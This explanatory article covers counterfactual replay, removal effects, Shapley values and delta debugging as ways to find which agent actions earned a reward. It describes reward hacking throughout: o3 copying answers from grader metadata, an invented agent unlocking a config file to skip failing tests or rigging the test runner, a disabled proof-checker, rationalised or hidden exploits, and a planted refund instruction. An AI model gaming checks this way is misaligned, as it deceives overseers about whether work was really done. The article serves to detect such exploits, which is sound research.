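# Counterfactual replay: finding which of an AI agent's actions earned its reward

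## What is counterfactual replay, and what question does it answer?

Counterfactual replay is a method for finding which actions an AI agent's reward depended on. A researcher uses the record of a finished run to restore the agent's working environment to an earlier moment, removes or changes one action, and lets the run continue until it earns a new reward. If the reward drops, it depended on that action, at least under the conditions of the replay. If the reward stays the same, the agent would have scored as well without the action. The method suits long runs that earn a single score at the end. One use is finding actions that raised a score by fooling the program that computed it.

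### Agents, episodes and credit

The agents here are language models that act through tools. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a typical set-up. The model works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with a shell, a Python interpreter and a folder of files. It reads the task description, then issues commands one at a time, reading the output of each before issuing the next, until it finishes or its 15 minutes run out. A grading program outside the sandbox then checks the files the agent has left to determine whether the task succeeded.

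An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task. A *step* is one action by the agent and the observation it gets back, and its *prefix* is everything in the episode before that step. The *checker* is the program or judge that assigns a reward based on how the episode ends, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reports that an episode usually lasts from 10 to more than 100 turns before that number arrives, and cites one software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward doesn't show which of those turns earned it. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working that out, and a step's *credit* is the share of the reward that a method assigns to it. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the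 problem to Minsky's work of 1961 and note that the field still has no settled mathematical definition of credit.

It becomes a practical problem in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model attempt the same task several times and computes for each attempt, in the simplest version:

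advantage = reward of the attempt − mean reward of all the attempts

Every token of the attempt then gets that advantage. If one attempt in four succeeds, each of its tokens gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, whether it helped choose the right tool or only formatted the output, and each token of the three failures gets −0.25. Zhang gives the example of a wrong tool call at turn 3, which gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Likewise, a trick that fooled the checker is reinforced as much as the legitimate work in the same attempt.

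Luck makes it harder to tell which actions earned a reward. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) describe credit assignment as measuring an action's influence on future rewards, which requires separating skill from luck. In a 100-step game from *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), the first action sends the agent down one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides the reward. On the luck branch, the agent has a 50% chance of a reward whatever it does. Only the first action contributed to a win on the luck branch, but an algorithm that spreads the reward evenly would encourage every action.

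### Reward hacking

Thaman defines *reward hacking* as obtaining high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the intended task. An *exploit step* is an action that raises the reward through a flaw in the scoring. In one of Thaman's episodes, OpenAI's model o3 had to find certain trace IDs in a 50-megabyte log, a job of roughly eight tool calls. The agent took two calls to list the task folder, notice a file of the grader's metadata with the answers in it, and copy them out.

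Anyone who reads that transcript will spot the exploit, but exploits in longer transcripts are harder to spot. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the term multi-step reward hacking for an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are needed together to get the return and none is enough alone. In one of the paper's test environments, a grid world, the agent is supposed to score with one block in view of a camera. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns to obstruct the camera first and then score twice. Obstructing the camera is an *enabling step*, an action that earns no reward itself but makes a later rewarded action possible. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, so the evidence may no longer be reliable by the time the reward arrives.

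In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models find such steps by reading transcripts. They collected 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, each containing at least one reward hack, and asked models to identify the hacking commands. The median transcript had more than a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands was one. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of commands it flagged that were hacks (about 70%) with the share of hacking commands it found (about 73%). Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the transcripts' length, the scattering of a hack's parts through the transcript, and the task knowledge needed to tell a hack from ordinary progress. In 128 of the 169 transcripts, a language model had inserted the hack into an originally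 honest transcript, so the score may not carry over to hacks that agents come up with themselves.

However, runs from public benchmarks show a similar scatter. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) examined 314 runs with reward hacking. The median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%, after a stretch of legitimate work. About a quarter of the exploits (110 of 419) began with one weakness and obtained the reward through another. For instance, an agent might first gain control of a file that the grader trusted, then later use that file to get the reward.

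Reading transcripts is still useful. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 caught 82% of hacked runs when it could see the agent's reasoning, at a threshold that flagged 5% of legitimate runs. With only actions and observations, it caught 44%. The monitor only had to flag the run, which is presumably easier than identifying the command that earned the reward.

### Would the reward have been the same without this action?

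Counterfactual replay asks how much an agent's action changed its reward. A transcript alone may not answer this, since it records only what the agent did. Zhang gives an example that goes roughly like this. The environment tosses a coin that nobody sees. The agent happens to press button A on heads and button B on tails, and the reward is always 1. Two different environments could produce this record. In the first, A always gives a reward of 1 and B does so only on tails, so pressing A instead of B raises the expected reward by a half. In the second, B always gives a reward of 1 and A does so only on heads, so pressing A instead of B lowers it by a half. No number of transcripts could show which environment the agent was in. Someone who can restore the environment to the moment before the choice, with the same coin result, can find out by pressing the other button.

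The simplest measure of an event's effect is the score of the original run minus the score of a run without the event, which is how *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) defines it. For a single step, this difference is called the *removal effect*. The definition doesn't specify how the run continues after the removed event. In a *recorded-action replay*, the sandbox executes the later actions exactly as the agent first issued them, while in a *fresh continuation*, the agent decides every later action anew. The two methods can give different values for the effect.

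Whether the reward depended on a step is easy to confuse with whether the step was correct. A step can be correct or mistaken without affecting the reward. For failed runs, *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates suboptimal actions from the decisive error, which is the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Failure attribution is the task of identifying that error. An action can also look bad in hindsight but have been the best choice given what the agent knew at the time. The trace IDs that o3 copied were the right ones, and Thaman's grader marked that run as correct, but a separate integrity monitor marked it as an exploit.

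Whether an action earned reward is also a separate question from what the agent intended. Zheng and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose core program, the kernel, checks proofs. The agent tried to edit a cache of build files but abandoned the attempt. It also switched off the kernel's check, which got an invalid proof accepted. The cache edit may be good evidence of what the agent intended, but it never reached the grader, so the reward did not depend on it.

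What an agent writes about its own purposes is also unreliable evidence. In Thaman's benchmark, agents gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the reward-hacking episodes, often presenting the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. One agent that had invented its results described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) addresses the worse case, where the agent makes up plausible reasoning that hides the exploit completely. Replay does not rely on the agent's explanations, but it does not establish the agent's purpose either.

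Counterfactual replay can also point to a step other than the one where the agent made its decision. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. If the call that issues the refund is removed, no money moves, so the outcome depended on that call. But the call only carried out the decision made one step earlier, and a developer who wants to prevent the next such refund should look at that earlier step.

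### Where the method comes from

Counterfactual replay comes partly from reinforcement learning with several agents, where a shared reward doesn't show what each agent contributed. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* defines a "wonderful life utility", roughly the change in the common score if one agent "had never existed". In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) explain the related difference reward, which compares the actual reward with the one the group would have got had a single agent taken some default action. They describe two drawbacks: each comparison needs its own simulation, and it is often unclear which default action to choose. They instead trained a network to estimate the value of each action an agent could have taken. Their baseline was the average of those estimates, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each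 action. Counterfactual replay returns to running simulations, so it has both drawbacks.

Counterfactual replay also comes from debugging. *Execution replay and debugging* (2000) surveyed ways to record a parallel program's run so that a programmer could re-execute it deterministically. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, by O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), describes a later tool of this kind, called RR. RR records whatever the processor would not reproduce by itself, mainly the results of operating system calls and the timing of interruptions, and feeds these back in when the program runs again. Shah applies the idea to agents and treats the language model's output as another input to record.

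Researchers have run such replays on language-model agents since 2025. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang and colleagues go through a failed run from the start and have a second model that knows the correct solution propose a repair for each action. They re-run everything after the repaired action and stop at the first repair that leads to success. *CausalFlow* (2026) likewise replaces a step and re-runs the rest. Shah instead has the same model make the decision again many times, which doesn't require a better action. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) add a control replay that restores the same state and repeats the original action, to measure how often the agent would have recovered anyway. All four start from failed runs, but the same operation also works on a successful run, where it is used to find what earned the reward.

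### An example episode

Here is an invented episode of that kind, small enough to take apart by hand. An agent gets a software project with ten tests, five of which pass at the start. A lock protects the file that configures the tests. After the agent submits, the checker runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if no test fails, and 0 otherwise. The agent takes eight steps:

1. It lists the files.
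2. It reads the test configuration.
3. It fixes one bug, which repairs three tests.
4. It unlocks the configuration file.
5. It marks the two tests that still fail as skipped.
6. It runs the tests.
7. It deletes a scratch note.
8. It submits.

The checker finds eight passing tests, two skipped ones and no failures. The reward is 1.

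## What happens to the reward when an action is removed, replaced or moved?

A researcher can remove an action from an episode, replace it, have the agent choose again, change what the agent saw, or move the action elsewhere in the sequence. These changes measure different things. Removing an action and replaying the rest as recorded is the easiest to follow, because the model plays no part in the replay.

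### Removing an action

The results below come from removing one step at a time from the example episode and executing the other seven as recorded. A step's removal effect is the original reward of 1 minus the reward without that step.

| Step removed | What the checker finds | Reward | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 or 7 | Eight passes, two skips, no failures | 1 | 0 |
| 3 (fix the bug) | Five passes, two skips, three failures | 0 | 1 |
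| 4 (unlock the configuration) | Eight passes, two failures, because the edit in step 5 meets a locked file | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (skip the failing tests) | Eight passes, two failures | 0 | 1 |
| 8 (submit) | No submission | 0 | 1 |

The legitimate bug fix and the exploit have the same removal effect, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The effects also add up to 4 in an episode that earned a reward of 1, so they aren't shares of the reward. The sum exceeds the reward when several steps are all needed to earn it.

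Step 8 is necessary only in the trivial sense that every successful episode ends with a submission, so we can't tell from its effect of 1 how the agent got past the tests.

The agent may have learned in step 2 that the configuration file could mark tests as skipped, even though the step looks useless. Replaying the recorded actions can't show this, because the recorded edit in step 5 already reflects whatever the agent learned in step 2.

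### TrajEvolve's labelling algorithm

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, use recorded-action replay to label each step of a successful episode as necessary or redundant, and then train agents with the labels. They worked mainly in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty set of redundant steps, R.
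2. Go through the steps from first to last. If step *t* is already in R, label it redundant and go on to the next step.
3. Otherwise, find the *dependent steps* of *t*, written D(t). These are the later steps whose actions are no longer possible if the agent skips *t*.
4. Replay the episode without *t*, without D(t) and without anything in R.
5. If the task still succeeds, label *t* redundant and add both *t* and D(t) to R.
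6. If the task fails, label *t* necessary.

Dependent steps are easy to find in ALFWorld because it returns "Nothing happens" when an action is impossible. Such an action presumably would not have affected the outcome anyway, but identifying it saves a replay because it inherits the redundant label.

In one of the paper's episodes, the agent has to put a clean knife on a side table. It opens two drawers without finding a knife, sees one on a countertop, takes it, washes it at the sink and carries it to the side table, in ten actions. Without the walk to the first drawer, the agent can't open that drawer, but the task still succeeds. The algorithm therefore labels both actions redundant, and does the same for the second drawer. Removing any of the other six actions makes the task fail. No later action depends on washing the knife, since the agent can carry a dirty one to the table, but the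 task then fails because the knife isn't clean. So the algorithm needs the checker's result as well as a list of the actions that became impossible.

A step can be redundant even though removing it alone causes failure. Wen and colleagues give the example of an agent that goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, goes back to the cabinet and takes out clothes. The trip to the bathroom and the walk back are both redundant. But if only the walk back is removed, the agent is still in the bathroom when it tries to take the clothes, and the task fails.

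The algorithm gets this case right because it works forwards and removes steps cumulatively. It tests the trip to the bathroom first and, because the task succeeds without it, leaves it out of all later replays. When it then tests the walk back, the agent is still at the cabinet, so the walk back is unnecessary too. If the algorithm worked backwards, it would test the walk back first and label it necessary.

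Working forwards doesn't always help. Suppose a light is off, the task requires it to be off at the end, and the agent presses the switch twice. Removing either press alone leaves the light on, so the algorithm would label both presses necessary, even though the agent could have skipped both. The label "redundant" is therefore safer than "necessary", since it rests on a replay that succeeded.

Wen and colleagues label every action that only gathers information, such as examining an object, as necessary without testing it. Removing such an action never makes a later recorded action impossible and never changes the outcome, so the test would find all of them redundant. This matters little in ALFWorld and WebShop, where most actions change the environment. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of scientific experiments, agents spend many steps reading instructions and taking measurements. There, the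 researchers use each action's verb to decide whether it gathers information, and test only the actions that don't.

In the example episode, the algorithm would label steps 1, 2 and 6 necessary by default, steps 3, 4, 5 and 8 necessary after a failed replay, and only step 7 redundant. Recorded-action replay alone would have labeled step 2 useless. Neither label for step 2 is based on evidence about what the agent learned from it.

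In the knife episode, the agent opened two drawers because it didn't know where the knife was. The default for information-gathering doesn't cover these actions, because opening a drawer changes the environment. But *LAMB* (2026) judges redundancy only by what the agent could have known before acting, so searching an unchecked place isn't redundant just because a shorter route turned out to exist.

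The difference between the two definitions matters in training. Wen and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward proportional to the share of redundant steps. This could in principle discourage searches that the agent needs, although their trained agents did better on both benchmarks.

### Recorded actions or a fresh continuation?

Replaying the remaining recorded actions shows whether that sequence needed the removed step to earn the reward, while letting the agent continue afresh shows whether it would have earned the reward anyway. The results can differ for almost any step in the example. Without the bug fix in step 3, the recorded actions continue unchanged and end in a submission with three failing tests. A live agent would probably run the tests, see the failures, and either fix the bug or skip all five failing tests. Without step 8, a live agent would presumably submit.

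Replaying the recorded actions takes little compute and is repeatable, but it is somewhat artificial, because an agent that had just read "permission denied" would not normally continue as if its edit had worked. Letting the agent choose its later actions again is more realistic, but it takes many runs, since the agent may decide differently each time.

Removing an action also means something different in a fresh continuation. If a researcher restores the moment before step 2 and lets the agent continue, the agent will probably read the configuration file again, so deleting the action amounts to sampling it again from the same agent. To find out whether the agent needed to read the file, the researcher has to stop it from doing so, by forcing a different action or hiding the file's contents. If the agent then finds the exploit less often, reading the file helped it find the exploit.

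Shah defines five interventions for fresh continuations: draw the action again, force a particular action, replace an observation, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on. Drawing the action again leaves the situation unchanged and measures how much the outcome depended on which action the agent happened to choose.

But redrawing one action also means redrawing every later action. Suppose the example agent, starting afresh, gets a reward 60% of the time, always by skipping tests. If a researcher restarts it just before step 1, the average reward drops from 1 to 0.6. It drops only because the agent has another chance not to cheat, but the difference of 0.4 looks like the effect of listing the files. A restart just before step 6 would give a reward nearly every time, because the skipped tests are already in place.

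Shah deals with this by looking for the *point of commitment*, the latest step at which drawing again still measurably changes the outcome. In the example, that would probably be step 4 or 5. In a test on an artificial three-step process in which only the middle step mattered, the rule correctly picked that step. The rule finds where the outcome became settled, but it does not separate a step's own effect from the effects of later choices. Shah suggests that separating them would require using the same random numbers in both branches, which is hard once the agent's inputs have diverged.

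### Replacing an action

A researcher who replaces an action has to choose what to put in its place, and the result depends on that choice. Canale and Soulis have a second model read a failed run and propose one replacement. The original agent then continues afresh, and the score is

repair = success rate after the proposed action − success rate after repeating the original action

with five continuations for each term. The second term comes from their control replay, also called a placebo replay.

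Canale and Soulis also discard free text in the proposed action, such as the stated reason for a refund. Otherwise the second model could pass the agent a plan, and the score would measure the plan as well as the action. They caution that a high score shows only that an action rescued the run, which may happen later than the original mistake.

*CausalFlow* samples several replacements for a step from a model given the preceding part of the run, the original step and feedback on the failure. For programming and mathematics tasks, it checks a replacement by re-executing the run. For web browsing, where the run can't be re-executed, a language model predicts from the edited record whether it would have succeeded. The browsing results therefore depend on the accuracy of these predictions, although replay was meant to remove the need for a model's judgement.

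Researchers can replace a thought the same way they replace an action. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with one that contradicts it, then has the agent regenerate everything after that step. If the final answer stays the same, the agent probably didn't rely on the reasoning it wrote down.

A single replacement can make the original action look good or bad, depending on how good the replacement is. Averaging over several alternatives makes the comparison less arbitrary. Haiyue Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, defines the contrast for a step as

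contrast = p(original action) − [p(alternative 1) + p(alternative 2) + p(alternative 3) + p(alternative 4)] / 4

where p(a) is the probability that the task succeeds if the agent takes action a at that point and then continues afresh. Suppose the original action leads to success in 12 of 16 continuations, and the alternatives in 12, 8, 4 and 8. The contrast is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. One of the alternatives did as well as the original, so a positive contrast doesn't mean that the agent found the only good action.

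Haiyue Zhang measured this contrast at 172 points in ALFWorld episodes, using 27,520 continuations in all. Each point had two independent batches, with 16 continuations for each of the five actions in each batch. The original action also gets fresh continuations. Its recorded outcome would be an unfair substitute, because an action followed by success once might usually be followed by failure.

The contrast can differ a lot from the effect of drawing the action again. Suppose an agent chooses one action 95% of the time, and every alternative ruins the task. If the agent draws again, it will still succeed about 95% of the time, so the step hardly seems to matter. But the contrast would be close to 1, because it gives each alternative the same weight however unlikely the agent was to choose it. The contrast is therefore more informative about how much depended on the choice, but less informative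 about how the agent usually behaves. It also covers only the four sampled alternatives, and a fifth might have been better than all of them.

### Altering what the agent saw

For steps like reading the configuration file, a researcher can keep the action and change what the agent gets back. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) did this with search results. Its agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times and sees at most ten passages per search. The questions come from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions usually require facts from more than one article.

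One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party, so the passage alone wasn't enough to answer the question. The agent used her name in its next search and found her party there. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a passage that helps in this way *bridge evidence*.

To see how common this is, they took 1,000 questions and deleted one passage at a time from what the agent had read. Everything before the deletion stayed as recorded, and the agent continued afresh from there. After dropping 74 episodes that had ended in a single turn, they had 23,322 deletions. For each one they computed three differences, with positive values meaning that the passage had helped:

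- **Answer:** the original answer's score minus the score without the passage. The score, F1, measures overlap with the correct answer.
- **Next query:** how well the agent's next search ranked the relevant passages in the original run, minus how well it did so without the passage.
- **Effort:** the number of turns without the passage minus the original number.

They rescaled each difference to run from 0 to 1 and added the three together. The first two observed differences ranged from −1 to 1 and the third from −2 to 3, so a passage that changed nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4. Passages that score higher count as helpful to the agent.

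They compared this score with a conventional measure of usefulness, which is how much a passage improves the answer of a model that sees only the question and that passage. The two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. By their count, 35.72% of the passages helped the agent but didn't help the model that read them in isolation.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that the 35.72% isn't a separate finding. Only 3.30% of the passages were useful in isolation, while 36.85% helped the agent, so 35.63% would count as bridge evidence by chance if the two measures were unrelated. They put more weight on a second comparison, which used the search system's relevance scores in place of the reading model. The correlation was again close to zero, and 27.16% of the passages counted as bridge evidence, though this left out the 59% of cases where two relevance scores disagreed.

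It is also unclear how much of the agent's score reflects the passages themselves. The median deletion changed nothing. On average, the agent's answers were slightly better without the deleted passage (by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1), and so were its next searches (by about 0.05), but it needed 0.13 more turns. Benefits and harms roughly cancelled out, as they might if the agent often reacted arbitrarily to small changes in its input. The researchers turned off random sampling but acknowledge that this doesn't make the model fully deterministic, and they report no placebo replays. Such noise would by itself push the correlation towards zero. Deleting clearly irrelevant passages would have given a useful comparison.

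The evidence on how bridge passages work doesn't depend on the deletions. Names that distinguished relevant from irrelevant passages appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names that appeared only in irrelevant passages. This fits the Lingle example, but the study did not find that the names came mainly from the bridge passages.

### Moving an action

Replay studies of language-model agents seem to keep actions in their original order. None of Shah's five interventions moves an action. *EchoPath* (2026) has a model cut a successful episode down to the actions needed to repeat it, and tells the model not to reorder them.

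Researchers have changed the order of what agents read. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that consult a stored history of past actions and their scores. Moving intact records within the history did not change the agents' decisions, but swapping scores between actions did. When memory was limited, the order in which records arrived could also matter. *The Default Trap* (2026) reverses the list of orders or reservations shown to an agent, to test whether its default choice depends on their position. These experiments show how an agent uses a list, but not whether its own actions had to come in a certain order.

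For that, the best guide is research on automated planning, where the dependence between actions is explicit. Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, give three reasons why action A may have to come before action B:

- A creates a condition that B needs. Unlocking the configuration file has to come before editing it.
- A needs a condition that B destroys. If a step read the scratch note, it would have to come before step 7, which deletes the note.
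- A destroys a condition that B creates for a later action. If a step reset the test configuration, it would have to come before step 5, or it would undo the skips on which the submission relies.

If none of these applies, directly or through other actions, the two can change places. Swapping steps 4 and 5 in the example gives a reward of 0, because the agent tries to edit a file before unlocking it. Swapping steps 6 and 7 changes nothing, since running the tests doesn't involve the scratch note. Of the seven swaps between neighbouring steps, only swapping 4 and 5 changes the reward.

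Steps 3, 4 and 5 all have a removal effect of 1, but moving them shows which ones depend on each other. The reward stays at 1 when the bug fix (step 3) is moved to just after step 5, so the fix is independent of the other two steps. Unlocking the file (step 4) can't come after step 5, so it matters because of the edit that follows. In a longer episode, such tests could help connect an enabling step with the exploit step that relies on it.

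This reasoning applies only to replaying the recorded actions. Swapping steps 5 and 6 leaves the reward at 1, but the test run would then show two failures instead of two skipped tests. An agent choosing its next action after seeing those failures might try to fix them. Moving an information-gathering step can therefore leave the reward unchanged in a recorded-action replay, even when the step's timing affected what the agent did next.

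Testing actions one at a time can also make their order look more rigid than it is. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (Noor and Siddiqui, 2024) describes a nine-action plan in which one lift carries two passengers. Standard methods for removing unnecessary ordering constraints between single actions can't remove any from this plan. But the four actions that serve the first passenger and return the lift can swap places as a block with the four that serve the second.

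Trying every order is impractical, since even eight steps can be ordered in 40,320 ways. *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (2011) also shows that finding the least constrained order is NP-hard, and hard even to approximate. A researcher would do better to test a few swaps between steps that plausibly depend on each other, such as steps that use the same file.

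## What if the reward depends on several actions together?

In the example episode, the removal effects add up to 4 for a reward of 1, because steps 3, 4, 5 and 8 were all needed and each gets full credit. Removal effects give too little credit when an agent has two ways of getting the reward, because removing either one leaves the other in place, so neither gets credit.

### Two routes to the same reward

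Suppose that in step 7 the agent doesn't delete a scratch note but changes the test runner so that it reports success. Everything else stays as before. The reward is now 1 if the agent submits (step 8) and also takes at least one of two routes:

- It changes the test runner (step 7).
- It fixes the bug, unlocks the configuration file and skips the two remaining tests (steps 3, 4 and 5).

The agent did both. If a researcher removes step 7, the tests still show no failures. If they remove step 3, 4 or 5, the test runner still reports success. Only removing step 8, the submission, changes the reward, so a researcher who removed one step at a time would conclude that only the submission mattered and miss both exploits. The removal effects add up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

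Removing steps in pairs would reveal the problem here, because the reward drops to 0 when step 7 is removed along with step 3, 4 or 5. But if an agent had three routes to the reward, we would have to remove three steps at once, and eight steps already have 256 subsets.

Failed runs have the same problem. If an agent makes two mistakes and either would ruin the task, correcting only one doesn't help. *FALAT* (2026) therefore looks for the smallest set of steps whose correction would restore the expected outcome. If that set contains a single step, that step is the decisive error in the usual sense.

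### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides a joint result among its contributors. To calculate it, we start with an empty episode, add the steps one at a time in random order, and replay the episode after each addition. Each replay runs the steps added so far in their original sequence. When the reward jumps from 0 to 1, the step just added gets the credit. A step's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of addition.

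As a formula, for an episode with T steps:

Shapley value of step t = sum over all sets Z without t of [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [v(Z and t) − v(Z)]

Here v(Z) is the reward when the replay executes only the steps in Z, and |Z| is the number of steps in Z. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in Z come before t.

In the original episode, the reward jumps when the last of steps 3, 4, 5 and 8 is added. Each is equally likely to be last, so each gets a credit of 0.25.

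In the variant, steps 1, 2 and 6 never change the reward and get 0. That leaves the order of the other five:

- **Step 3** completes the reward only if steps 4, 5 and 8 come before it and step 7 comes after it. It must be fourth and step 7 fifth, which has a probability of 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05. The same goes for steps 4 and 5.
- **Step 7** completes the reward if step 8 comes before it, unless steps 3, 4 and 5 do too. Step 8 precedes step 7 in half of the orders, and all four precede it in a fifth of them. The value is 1/2 − 1/5 = 0.30.
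- **Step 8** completes the reward if step 7 comes before it (1/2 of the orders) or steps 3, 4 and 5 all do (1/4). Both are true in 1/5 of the orders, which should count only once. The value is 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/5 = 0.55.

The values add up to 0.55 + 0.30 + 3 × 0.05 = 1.

The Shapley value gives credit to the steps on both routes, but the numbers need careful interpretation. Step 8, the submission, gets more than half of the credit, even though every successful episode ends with a submission. If the researcher treats the submission as given and divides the credit among the other steps, step 7 gets 0.75 and steps 3, 4 and 5 get about 0.08 each.

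The values also depend on how the record divides the agent's work into steps. If the agent had done the work of steps 3, 4 and 5 in one command, that command and step 7 would get 1/6 each, and the submission 2/3. Step 7's share would fall from 0.30 to 0.17 even though the agent did the same work. The bug fix and the skipped tests still get the same credit, so the Shapley value is no better than the removal effect for distinguishing honest work from an exploit.

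### Removing actions cumulatively

*TrajEvolve*'s labelling algorithm handles some redundancy because once it finds a redundant step, it leaves that step out of all later replays. But when there are two routes to the reward, the result depends on which step the algorithm starts with. The table does not account for the algorithm's rule of keeping every information-gathering step.

| Step | Removal effect | Working from the front | Working from the back | Shapley value |
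|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | 0 | Redundant | Redundant | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0 | Redundant | Necessary | 0.05 each |
| 7 | 0 | Necessary | Redundant | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | Necessary | Necessary | 0.55 |

If the algorithm works from the front, it drops steps 3, 4 and 5 because step 7 is still in place, and then has to keep step 7. If it works from the back, it drops step 7 first and has to keep the other three. Both answers are correct in that the remaining steps earn the reward. But if a researcher used the front-to-back labels to penalize redundant steps in training, the penalty would fall on the bug fix in steps 3, 4 and 5, which is the only honest repair in the episode.

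### Delta debugging

Sometimes a researcher doesn't need shares of the credit, only a small set of actions that earns the reward by itself. Software testers have a method for this type of search, called *delta debugging*. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, use it to reduce an input that crashes a program to the part that matters. Applied to an episode, with "keeps the reward" in place of "still crashes", the algorithm runs as follows:

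1. Split the actions into two parts and replay each part alone.
2. If one part keeps the reward, discard the rest and start again with that part.
3. Otherwise, leave out one part at a time. If the reward survives, discard the part that was left out and continue with the others.
4. If neither works, split the actions into twice as many parts and repeat.
5. Stop when each part is a single action and removing any of them loses the reward.

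In the variant, the first half (steps 1 to 4) earns nothing, but the second half (steps 5 to 8) earns the reward. Steps 7 and 8 together are enough to earn it, but neither is enough alone. The search takes six replays. In the original episode, the required steps lie on both sides of the first split, so the search takes 26 replays to arrive at steps 3, 4, 5 and 8.

The result is always *1-minimal*, meaning that the reward disappears if you remove any single action. It may not be the smallest set that earns the reward. In the variant, steps 3, 4, 5 and 8 are also 1-minimal, although steps 7 and 8 would be enough. A 1-minimal set can contain pairs of useless actions, such as two presses of a light switch that cancel out. Delta debugging sometimes removes such a pair, if both presses fall into the same part.

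In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a draft of the same paper, Zeller describes a case much like an agent's episode. The Mozilla browser crashed when a user printed a certain web page, and a recording of the session contained 95 user actions. After 82 automated replays, three remained: pressing Alt+P, pressing the mouse button on "Print" and releasing it. The user's changes to the margins and the file name had nothing to do with the crash.

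In the worst case, n actions require n² + 3n tests, which would have been 9,310 for those 95 actions. At best, the number grows with the logarithm of n. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes a version in which the number of tests is at most proportional to n, provided every test gives a clear result. Replays may not always give one, since leaving out an early action can make later ones fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. Another version, ProbDD, estimates how likely each element is to matter. It is faster but does not guarantee 1-minimality, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024).

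*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method, and agent episodes can violate all of them:

- **Monotonicity:** adding actions to a set that earns the reward never loses it. An action that resets the test configuration would break this assumption.
- **Unambiguity:** only one set of actions is responsible. The variant has two, and the search returns one of them with no sign that the other exists.
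- **Consistency:** every subset gives a definite result.

Zeller also ran into this ambiguity, because the web page contained several elements of the type that crashed the browser and the algorithm returned one of them. He suggests running the search again on the remainder. In the variant, this means removing step 7 permanently and searching again, which returns steps 3, 4, 5 and 8.

A reduced set may also produce the result in a different way from the original. When Zeller fed random characters to a program called Flex, the algorithm reduced the input to 2,121 characters if any crash counted, but only to 6,749 if the crash had to occur at the same place in the program as before. A researcher studying an agent could similarly require the checker's full report, not only the reward, to stay the same.

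### A test with two interacting steps

In a fresh continuation, leaving out a step means letting the agent choose again. Shah uses this definition to calculate Shapley values for failed runs. The value of a set of steps Z is the probability of a bad outcome when the replay keeps the recorded actions in Z and the agent chooses all the others again. The number of sets doubles with every step, so Shah's program samples random orders of the steps and pairs each with its reverse to reduce noise.

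He tested this on an artificial three-step process in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The exact total effect is 1 − q² = 0.91, which makes q, the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong, 0.3. The probability of a bad outcome is therefore 1 with both steps held, 0.3 with one held, and 0.09 with neither. Each step's exact share is the average of its two possible contributions:

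[(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] / 2 = 0.455

The program's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about 0 for the third, which sum to 0.909. Measuring the steps one at a time would give a total of 1.61, which is far too high. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one and has an effect of 0.91, and redrawing the later one alone has an effect of 0.7.

The shares add up to 0.91 rather than 1 because the process would have gone wrong 9% of the time anyway. Likewise, if an agent usually earns a reward in 60% of its attempts, the steps of a successful episode share only 0.4. The test confirms that the program can recover a known interaction between two steps. It gives little indication of how many samples would be needed for a real agent's episode, which would have dozens of steps and unknown probabilities.

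### Using each replay for every step

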